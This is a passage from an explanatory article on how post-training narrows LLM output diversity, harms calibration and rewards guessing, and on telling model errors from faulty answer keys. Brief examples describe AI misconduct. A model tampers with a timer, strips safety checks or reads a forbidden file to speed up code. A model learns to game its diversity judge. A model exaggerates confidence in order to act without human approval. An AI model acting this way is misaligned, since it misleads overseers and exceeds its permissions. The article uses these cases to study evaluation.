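| Distance in meaning | Numerical summaries of what each answer is about | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Effective number of answers | The same summaries, on a scale from 1 (all identical) to 16 (all unrelated) | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Contradiction | Whether one answer implies or contradicts another | 1.16 | 1.12 |

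Think's stories used more varied language than the base model's but were much more similar to one another in content. A language model judge preferred them to the base model's stories 97% of the time.

The next table shows diversity measured as distance in meaning, averaged over all 15 tasks. Each stage's figure is the change in diversity, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Route | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
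|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The Instruct stage began with a model that had already lost 62%, so the 38% loss in its row means that the second round of fine-tuning restored some variety. DPO then removed much of it, whereas in Think there was little left for DPO to remove. Karouzos and colleagues credit the broader data for the restoration, which is plausible. But the two sets of SFT data also differ in other ways, such as whether they include written-out reasoning, and the researchers didn't train models that differed only in the number of sources.

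RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive given how little the training achieved, since a model that has barely changed will keep most of its variety. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model got 56% right on its first answer and the RL-Zero versions got 50% to 61%, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time. The exception is a version trained longer on code, which rose from 1.6% to 66.5% on HumanEval. Its programs as a whole stayed as varied as the base model's, although the correct ones were more alike.

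Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, to test whether the reasoning caused the sameness. They conclude that this didn't restore variety on any task. Most of their scores fit that conclusion, but variety roughly doubled on the three summarization tasks. For Reddit posts it rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became much worse, so a good part of the recovered variety may have been mistakes.

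### How much of the loss is errors

Suppose a base model answers a math problem 16 times and gives eight right answers and eight different wrong ones. If training corrects the wrong ones, the answers become less varied but nothing useful is lost. To distinguish this from a real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety both among all the answers and among only the correct ones on each task with checkable answers.

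On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, variety among all answers fell by 0.222, from 0.291 in the base model to 0.069 in Instruct. Among correct answers, it fell by 0.138, from 0.196 to 0.058. So about 62% of the narrowing remained among correct answers. The same calculation gives the following shares for the other tasks.

| Task | Share of the narrowing found among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions about format) | 91% |
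| Algebra | 70% |
| GSM8K | 65% |
| MBPP | 62% |
| Geometry | 60% |
| HumanEval | 10% |

*Base model compared with Instruct, calculated from the published diversity scores.*

The study's summary gives somewhat lower shares for format instructions (83%) and math (57–64%). It also lists 38% of the narrowing on MBPP as genuine, which contradicts the study's scores. The 38% may instead be the share that came from removing errors.

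These shares are rough because the two models' correct answers come from partly different problems. The base model solved very few HumanEval problems, presumably the easiest, and correct programs for easy problems tend to look alike. The 10% could therefore be too low. A separate comparison of program structure gives some support to the contrast between the two programming tests, since correct programs became much more alike on MBPP, while their similarity hardly changed on HumanEval.

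So training does more than remove mistakes on most of these tasks. However, according to Karouzos and colleagues, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that models trained on preferences keep more diversity among their high-quality outputs than other models do. A base model's variety is less useful if much of it is unusable.

### Whether the model can still find the answer

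A model that used to solve a problem in three ways and now solves it in one has lost variety, but it still solves the problem. To find out whether it has lost the ability, researchers use **pass@k**, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k.

With a 5% chance per try, 64 tries succeed 96% of the time. With no chance per try, they never do. The measure can't tell a lost ability from a very rare one, though. At one chance in 10,000, 64 tries succeed only 0.6% of the time. (In practice, researchers often draw more than *k* answers and calculate how often a random *k* of them would include a correct one. If three answers out of ten are right, a random pair includes a right one 53% of the time.)

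On GSM8K, each of the Olmo 3 models in the study solved 94–97% of problems within 16 tries. On most other tasks, the trained models did at least as well as the base model.

| Task | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 75.6% | 78.8% | 81.2% |
| Geometry | 50.3% | 59.7% | 63.3% |
| MBPP | 54.0% | 58.0% | 53.2% |
| HumanEval | 14.0% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| IFEval | 74.1% | 91.7% | 89.3% |
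| TruthfulQA | 28.5% | 19.3% | 19.6% |

*Problems with at least one correct answer in 16.*

This is fairly strong evidence that most of the lost variety did not reflect a loss of ability, at least on tasks like these. Training could still have made the model unable to solve some problems, which the totals would not show if it also became able to solve others.

The opposite happened on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. The drop of about nine percentage points means that each trained model had a net loss of about 75 questions that the base model had answered correctly at least once. The RL-Zero models stayed between 27.5% and 30.6%, so the drop seems to come from SFT and DPO. Majority voting didn't help either. The Think model scored 8.6% with one answer and 6.9% with a majority vote over 16, because its most common answer was often the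 misconception.

Scores this low suggest strict grading, which may have rejected some true answers. Even so, TruthfulQA is the study's clearest example of training making a correct but unusual answer rarer, which is what developers should worry about.

Repeated sampling is also less useful when a model's answers are less varied. On GSM8K, majority voting raised the base model's score by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, mostly because Think was already right 93% of the time. Two models that both scored about 49% on algebra allow a fairer comparison. Voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 for a Think model answering without reasoning, and the Think model's correct answers were about half as varied.

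### The dispute over RLVR

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Pass@k is central to the argument because the answer can change with *k*.

A base model might solve each of ten problems 5% of the time. After RLVR, it might always solve six of them and never solve the other four.

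| | One try | 64 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 5% | 96% |
| After RLVR | 60% | 60% |

Someone who uses only the first answer would call this a huge improvement, but a user who can generate 64 answers and check them would prefer the base model.

According to Wen, Liu and colleagues, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared several models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) with their base models. The RLVR models did better with one try, but the base models improved faster with more tries and eventually overtook them. Yue and colleagues proposed that the base model already contains every correct line of reasoning, and that RLVR makes some of them more likely while losing others.

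Wen, Liu and colleagues reply that with so many tries a base model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. This is a real risk on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 1,024 tries 64% of the time. Their own test, described earlier, therefore also required sound reasoning. The RLVR model's steady lead in that test was on the AIME. A language model judged the reasoning, and to guard against its mistakes they had it check each solution several times and compared lenient and strict ways of combining its verdicts.

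Their results on other tests were less clear. On two easier math tests, the base model solved most problems within a few tries, leaving little room for RLVR to improve. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, RLVR brought no improvement. Wen, Liu and colleagues also list studies that don't clearly support either side. Liu and colleagues found new patterns of reasoning after RLVR but lower pass@k, while Chen and colleagues found that pass@k improved even at 1,024 tries.

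In later tests, RL-trained models outperformed their base models at moderate numbers of tries. All six RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 solved more algebra and geometry problems in 16 tries than the base model. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and tested it on olympiad problems. The trained model led its base model by 18 points with one try and by 5 points with 32. The lead shrank with more tries, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the experiment didn't use enough tries to show whether the base model would catch up.

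RLVR may well do both, depending on the problems and the length of training. In either case, a checker that rejects correct solutions would add to the losses, and none of these comparisons measures how many solutions were lost this way.

### One strategy in many wordings

Two correct solutions can look different and still rest on the same idea. Lee and colleagues describe three solutions to one problem. The first two use the same method, based on the discriminant of a quadratic equation, but arrange the algebra differently. The third uses a different method but notation similar to the second's. Standard diversity measures scored the first two as more varied than the second and third.

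Lee and colleagues asked 17 people with engineering-related degrees to judge whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. Two people judged each of 80 pairs, and they agreed on 80% of them. Standard measures of similarity often disagreed with these judgments. One reason is that correct solutions share a lot of text whatever their method, such as the restated problem and the final answer. For the typical problem, about 61% of the words overlapped. Another is that light rewording could make two solutions with the same method score as less similar than two with different methods.

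They then had GPT-5.2 sort solutions by approach, and its labels matched the human ones 85% of the time. They used its labels to count the average number of different strategies among 16 correct solutions. Ordinary GRPO lowered this average from 2.30 to 1.79 for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 1.96 to 1.76 for the 7-billion-parameter one. They counted only on problems that the smaller model could solve many times, so the figures are weak evidence about hard problems, where an unusual strategy might matter most.

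Lee and colleagues compared sets of solutions of the same size and found that majority voting and picking the best answer both gave better results when the set covered more strategies. They also fine-tuned a model to look for several approaches, but this helped mainly on problems where the model could carry out the alternatives.

### Training methods that preserve variety

Several remedies for collapse described earlier change the training objective, while others change the data or add a reward for variety. The remedies have different drawbacks.

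Broader SFT data may be the easiest way to keep answers varied. Two Olmo 3 models can be roughly compared after SFT, when both answer without reasoning. On algebra, both were right 56% of the time, but the model trained on many sources had twice the variety of the one trained on two (0.132 against 0.066). On GSM8K, it had nearly twice the variety but was 4 points less accurate. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the two-source model had learned to reason before answering. Later training stages also removed most of the gain in variety.

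In RLVR, developers can add a reward for variety. Lee and colleagues tested two methods that do this, DQO and DIVER. DQO rewards answers that are far apart in meaning. One version of DIVER rewards different wording, and another rewards different equations.

| Training | Correct, one try | Correct within 32 tries | Strategies in 16 correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 19.1% | 66.5% | 1.96 |
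| GRPO | 37.1% | 71.7% | 1.76 |
| DQO | 31.9% | 66.2% | 1.51 |
| DIVER, wording | 38.4% | 72.2% | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 39.4% | 71.1% | 1.57 |

*Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy is on olympiad problems.*

DQO lowered first-try accuracy by 5 points and still left the model with fewer strategies than ordinary GRPO. DIVER was slightly more accurate than GRPO on the first try, which may be reason enough to use it, but it didn't preserve strategies in this model either. On the 3-billion-parameter model, DQO and the equation version of DIVER kept slightly more strategies than GRPO, though still far fewer than the base model. About 81% of DIVER's gain in varied wording during training came from solutions that used the same approach.

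Developers can reward different strategies directly. While training the 3-billion-parameter model, Lee and colleagues used a Qwen model to sort each batch of correct solutions by approach. In one version, a solution whose approach appeared *n* times received a bonus of 1/√*n*. If seven correct solutions used algebra and one used geometry, the geometry solution would receive a bonus of 1 and each algebra solution about 0.38.

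Accuracy with one try held up, at 29.7% compared with 27.8% for GRPO. But the number of strategies counted by GPT-5.2, which had played no part in the training, fell from 2.30 to 1.43, lower than with no bonus. The Qwen judge's count fell much less, from 2.03 to 1.66. The model had learned to write solutions that this particular judge would count as different.

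## How post-training damages calibration

If a model gives ten different answers when asked the same question ten times, the disagreement is a warning that it doesn't know. Post-training tends to make the answers more alike, so the model may give the same wrong answer all ten times, with no warning. It has then lost some of its **calibration**, the match between how confident it is and how often it is right.

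### Measuring calibration

To calculate the **expected calibration error (ECE)**, researchers group a model's answers by confidence and find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by group size. The **Brier score** needs no groups. It is the average over all answers of

(confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

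Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Its scores depend on the confidence it states.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

A model that assigns 90% confidence to each of ten answers and gets six right has an ECE of 0.9 − 0.6, or 0.30. Its Brier score is 0.33, because the six right answers add 0.01 each and the four wrong ones add 0.81 each, for a total of 3.30.

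Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that any model can push its ECE toward zero by always stating its average accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% has a perfect ECE, but its confidence gives no clue about which answers are wrong. The **AUROC** measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

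### Three kinds of confidence

A model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, how often it gives that answer across repeated samples, or the level of certainty it writes in its response. When asked whether 1900 was a leap year, a model might assign "no" a token probability of 70%, answer "no" in seven out of ten samples, and write that it is 95% sure.

For a one-word answer, token probability and agreement between sampled answers are nearly the same, because sampling follows the token probabilities. They can differ in longer answers, where a model can be unsure of its next word even when every likely answer means the same thing. Stated confidence is text that the model has learned to write, so it may not match either of the other measures. Training can therefore harm one kind of confidence without harming another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note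 that in models trained to follow instructions, stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities.

### From GPT-4 to recent models

The best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities for A, B, C and D closely matched how often each option was right, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the charts.

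Pretraining tends to produce calibrated token probabilities because it penalizes bad predictions. If a model gave 90% to options that were right 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training would lower them. Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers can undo this calibration. Suppose that on many similar questions, a model gives one option 60% and another 40%, and each is right that often. If the model samples at those rates, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always picks the likelier option, it is right 60% of the time. Even with a perfect answer key, the reward therefore pushes that option's probability toward 100%, although the option is still right only 60% of the time.

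Losing this kind of calibration isn't always bad. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model must produce some falsehoods, because it spreads probability over plausible guesses about facts it couldn't learn. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that says "I don't know" when asked for those birthdays is less calibrated in this sense but more useful. The damage is worse when training also removes the other signs of doubt.

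It is hard to say how current commercial models compare with GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Much of the recent evidence comes from smaller open models.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) tested the calibration of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's stated confidence. The researchers trained the model with RLVR on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would often have reason to be unsure. On these questions, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

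The trained model seems to have claimed to be almost 100% sure of nearly everything. A model that always claims 100% has an ECE and a Brier score equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.50, and the trained model's scores fit that pattern on HotpotQA and the other tests. Its ECE improved on HotpotQA because it was right more often, but its stated confidence was no help in telling which answers to trust. The base model's stated confidence was poor too, so the fact that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions doesn't show that base models can describe their own confidence well.

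### When ten samples give one answer

In *The Alignment Tax* (March 2026), Liu sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and grouped similar answers together. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Agreement on those questions is complete whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.500 by definition.

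Token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are at each token, kept a little information, with an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked worse than chance across the whole test, with an AUROC of 0.427.

The 40% figure depends on how Liu grouped the answers and how long they could be. Liu grouped them by shared pairs of letters, which measures wording more than meaning. Grouping them by numerical summaries of their meaning raised the figure to 79%. Liu also limited answers to 40 tokens. In a smaller test of 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens cut the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group from 32% to 8%, partly because longer answers have more room to differ in wording.

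The problem also varies greatly between model families.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | 28.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | not tested | 5.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Mistral-7B | not tested | 1.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0% | 0.5% |

*Share of 200 TruthfulQA questions on which all ten answers fell into one group.*

Post-training doesn't have to make agreement useless, and anyone who relies on agreement should test it on their own model. Liu blames DPO more than SFT because Zephyr's figure rose from 1.5% after SFT to 4.0% after DPO. But that rise is only from three questions to eight, and the average number of distinct answers fell by about the same amount at each stage.

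Liu also argues that DPO reduces token entropy less than it reduces variety among answers. Zephyr's figures suggest the opposite. After DPO, the model had 66% of the base model's token entropy but 86% of its average number of distinct answers. The 0.603 figure is better evidence that token probabilities can stay informative when agreement doesn't.

### Evaluators who mark down doubt

A model can also stop expressing doubt in words. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) asserts that RLHF rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. An experiment by Hosking and colleagues gives this some support. Crowdworkers reported too many errors in cautious answers and missed more errors in assertive ones. Instructions for automatic graders can have a similar bias. WildBench has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and Kalai and colleagues found that under its scoring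 guide, "I don't know" may score lower than a "fair" answer that contains invented facts.

Even a mild dislike of hedging among raters could be enough for training to remove it. Suppose a model hedges half of its answers, and raters prefer the firm version of the same answer 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, the formula for RLHF's optimum gives a model that hedges only 1.7% of its answers. If raters can't tell which answers are wrong, training removes hedges from wrong answers as readily as from right ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right answers that sound hesitant.

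Removing "I'm not sure" improves a model's calibration on questions it nearly always answers correctly. If a model hedges every answer, the hedges don't help users tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

### Why guessing pays

Grading against an answer key can encourage overconfidence even if no evaluator dislikes doubt, because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever a guess has any chance of being right. For example, a random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model that makes up birthdays for 1,000 strangers will get about three right and outscore a model that admits it doesn't know any of them.

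Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *L* points. Guessing pays only if

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L* > 0, which means *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 3/4, or 75%. At 60% confidence, a guess loses 0.6 points on average. At 75% it breaks even, and at 90% it gains 0.6. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

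Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". WildBench is the exception. Benchmark scores influence which models developers build and release, and RLVR commonly uses the same scoring as its reward.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up paper in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower than o4-mini's.

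The researchers then tested a simple way to reduce errors by GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and declined if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question and graded by it, the method improved scores at every penalty they tried.

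Stating the rule wasn't enough to make the models cautious, though. Kalai and colleagues found that without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. This is strong evidence that leading models from late 2025 were overconfident, but it doesn't show how much of that overconfidence comes from accuracy-based grading. The derivation shows only that such grading rewards guessing.

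### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched a test called AA-Omniscience that counts wrong answers separately from refusals. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and refusals. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports early rates of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

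The rate can also change a lot between versions of a model. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. The newer model also led the company's overall ranking at the time, which suggests that capable models don't have to guess heavily.

A model can have a low rate without being good or well calibrated. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, 1%, belongs to a model with only one billion parameters. It declines 99% of the questions it doesn't get right, and a model that small probably knows few of the answers. A high rate can also make a knowledgeable model look worse than it is. A model that gets 90 out of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the other ten has a rate of 100%. One that gets 20 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 60 has a rate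 of 25%, although it makes twice as many errors.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

The easiest repair is to convert a model's confidence into better calibrated probabilities after training. Liu fitted a curve that turns token entropy into a probability of being wrong, which reduced the expected calibration error on TruthfulQA from 0.182 to 0.021. But a curve like this doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so token entropy was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

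Training on unanswerable questions can teach a model when to decline, but not how sure to be when it does answer. Damani and colleagues trained that skill directly. Their model states a confidence *q* with each answer and earns

correct − (*q* − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The second term is the Brier score of that one answer. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81.

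If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence *q* equals *p*, and that maximum is *p*². Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. When that answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20.

A reward for calibration alone can be maximized by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Whether adding a reward for correctness fixes this depends on the scoring rule. If the calibration term were logarithmic, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence would earn 0. With a Brier term, any answer that has some chance of being right and is given with honest confidence earns more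 on average than a deliberate mistake.

| | Base model | Ordinary RLVR | RLVR with Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Six other tests: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other tests: ECE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Six other tests: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The new reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point. Most of the benefit came from the reward, not extra reasoning, since prompting the ordinary RLVR model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. When Damani and colleagues weighted each sampled answer by its stated confidence, the vote was also more accurate than a simple majority.

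A separate model trained to judge the RLVR model's answers came close on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07. In math, it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.78 against 0.67). This approach requires running a second large model, but it doesn't change how the first one is trained.

A model trained this way may only learn to appear calibrated. The ECE of 0.03 can't rule this out, because a model that gave every answer 62% confidence would also have an ECE near zero. That model's Brier score would be about 0.24, only slightly worse than the trained model's 0.21. The AUROC of 0.69 shows that the trained model did learn to distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but less than the fall in ECE suggests. On unfamiliar questions, it also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

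Calibration can break down again if anything else rewards high confidence. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves this for systems that may act without human approval when their stated confidence is high enough. If the threshold is 80% and the true chance of success is 70%, saying 80% lowers the model's expected reward from the Brier term by 0.01, so exaggerating increases its total reward if acting alone adds more than that. A later round of RLHF with raters who dislike hedging could plausibly create the same incentive.

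A reward for calibration also depends on the checker that marks answers right or wrong. Damani and colleagues counted a HotpotQA answer as correct only if it matched the key exactly. If a checker always rejects a correct answer because of its unusual form, a model that gives this answer gets the highest reward by stating zero confidence in it. The model would be perfectly calibrated to the checker's verdicts, but its users would learn to distrust a correct answer.

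## How to tell a real error from a surprising competence

When a model's answer differs from the answer key, at least one of them is wrong. The more accurate the model is, the less likely it is to be the one that's wrong. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 answers in a key are wrong, the model's mistakes are independent of the key's, and the two never give the same wrong answer.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 60% of them right, and never gives the same wrong answer as the answer key. If the key is right on 95% of the model's 600 correct answers, the two agree on 570 questions, and the key is wrong on the other 30. They therefore disagree on 430 of the 1,000 questions, and the model is right on 30 of those, or about 7%. If the model is instead right 97% of the time, the same calculation gives about 79 disagreements, and the model is right in about 49 of them, or 62%.

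For a model with accuracy *a* and a key with error rate *k*, the share of disagreements in which the model is right is

*a* × *k* / (1 − *a* × (1 − *k*)).

| Model's accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 questions | Model is right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 430 | 30 | 7% |
| 80% | 240 | 40 | 17% |
| 90% | 145 | 45 | 31% |
| 97% | 79 | 49 | 62% |
| 99% | 60 | 50 | 83% |

Once the model's accuracy passes about 95%, it is more likely than not to be right when it disagrees with this key. Always siding with the key is therefore sensible only with a weaker model.

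Published reviews of disputed answers also differ widely in the share they attribute to faulty questions or labels. *KLEAR* (2026), a study of language models in Korean, sorted 5,808 incorrect responses by cause and attributed 342 (6%) to defective questions. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) found that the human annotators were wrong in 10 of o3-mini's 35 supposed errors and 13 of GPT-4o's 31. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts regrade six physics benchmarks and attributed 63% of the audited errors to the benchmarks. These studies chose and classified their cases differently, so their results don't trace the curve in the table. Some of the defective questions had no right answer, so a faulty question doesn't always mean the model was right.

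### What shared mistakes change

A hard question can fool both the model and the person who wrote the answer key. Suppose the model is still 97% accurate and the key 95% accurate on 1,000 questions, but the model is right on only half of the 50 questions the key gets wrong. The model then makes 25 mistakes on those questions and 5 on the other 950.

If the model's 25 mistakes all differ from the key's, the model is right in 25 of 55 disagreements, or 45%. If they all match the key's, it is right in 25 of 30, or 83%. The second result looks better for the model, but half of the key's errors now look like correct answers, so nobody will review them.

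In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up samples from 15 older benchmarks by giving each question to several leading models and inspecting every question where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. One question included the sentence "You had 14 bags" and then asked how many bags there were, but the key gave the answer as 2. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the apparent failures came from faulty questions or labels. They call their error counts a lower bound, because the method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the key.

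Several models can also agree on a wrong answer when the key is right. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models Vendrow and colleagues tested said that "it" was the pen, not the coffee. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. A developer who treated agreement between models as proof that the key was wrong would have changed correct labels to wrong ones.

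*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured how often a label is wrong when every model disagrees with it, using image classifiers instead of language models. People have relabeled the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, from scratch and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images where all 66 classifiers disagreed with the original label, 61% of the labels were wrong. Another 26% of these images had a correct label but showed several objects, so the classifiers may have named a different one. Only 11% were correctly labeled images of a single object that no classifier could name, which is what a developer might expect to find in this group.

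Requiring unanimity also misses most of the bad labels. Guo's formula is

share of wrong labels among the flagged images = π × *c* / *f*,

where π is the share of wrong labels overall, *c* is the share of all wrong labels that get flagged, and *f* is the share of images flagged. The 66 classifiers together flagged 3.8% of the images, so *c* is about 21%. One classifier alone flagged about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had wrong labels, which makes *c* about 63%. A developer with little time for review might start with the unanimous cases, but can't assume the rest of the key is clean.

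Agreement among models also doesn't settle whether a particular answer is an error. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed. In one, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the correct answer in the key was to check the pulse. No clinician had ruled on these questions, so the study lists them as needing review rather than as errors.

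### Three questions behind one verdict

An evaluator who marks an output wrong may mean that the result is incorrect, that it isn't what the person wanted, or that the model reached it in an unacceptable way. Each complaint needs different evidence, so it helps to ask about them separately.

Suppose a developer asks a model to make a program run faster. If the model tampers with the timer, the reported speed is false. If it removes the safety checks, the program does run faster, but not in the way the developer meant. If it copies a faster version from a file it had no permission to open, the result may be correct and exactly what the developer wanted, but the method is still unacceptable. The dispute over the airline upgrade was about intent, so checking the booking would not have resolved it.

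An unusual method may still be sound, so whether a method was expected and whether it is correct are separate questions. CORE-Bench tests whether models can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the team that runs the benchmark, reports that the model often used a correct technique the team hadn't expected, and the automatic grader marked it wrong. After the team checked the answers by hand, accepted eight more and dropped one impossible task, the score rose from 78% to 95%. These grading faults were much harder to see when the team built the benchmark and the best models scored around 20%.

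Other right answers rest on bad reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 written solutions. Of the 154 with a correct final answer, 24 (16%) contained a real mistake in the reasoning. Those 24 are acceptable if only the final answer matters, but not if someone will reuse the argument.

### Tests that don't depend on anyone's opinion

The easiest test is to run the checker on answers from the key that have been reworded by Xin's method, which keeps their meaning the same. If the key lists 1/3, the checker must also accept 12/36. A program does the rewriting, and nobody has to judge the results. The program can also change an answer's meaning, for instance by adding one to a number, and the checker must then reject it.

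Xin applied 43 kinds of change to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. The program Xin ran under two settings gave different verdicts on about half of the equivalent answers. Xin also counted crashes separately from rejections, which matters in training because a crash is not evidence that the answer was wrong.

This test can't detect a wrong key because it assumes the key is correct. For the mislabeled triangle, it would have confirmed that the checker accepted every way of writing 48. It also covers only the rewrites someone thought to include, so it doesn't cover a new proof or a differently organized program, which isn't a rewrite of the old one.

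Formal proof is the best test available for an unexpected piece of mathematics, provided someone has translated the claim correctly. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions, so it doesn't matter how strange the argument looks. But if the formal definition of a leap year left out the rule about centuries, Lean would accept a proof that 1900 was a leap year. Translations do go wrong, and Xin cites an audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues in which automatic tools flagged 4,833 possible faults in five sets of Lean problems. The lack of a formal proof is weak evidence against an answer, because it may only mean that nobody has managed to formalize it yet. Formal proof also can't show whether a reply to an upset customer was good.

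Developers can test many other claims by trying them out. For example, they can run a program on thousands of new inputs and compare its output with that of a trusted program. This avoids rejecting a program for using an unexpected function name, as some tests in the coding benchmarks did. People could judge Move 37 in a similar way, by how the game played out.

Trials like these still need a sensible tolerance for small differences. CORE-Bench ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a range calculated from the three results. When all three were identical, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a failure. A single success can also be luck, so a risky plan that worked once may still have been a bad one. Some ideas, such as a surprising drug dose, are too dangerous to try.

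### Blind review by experts

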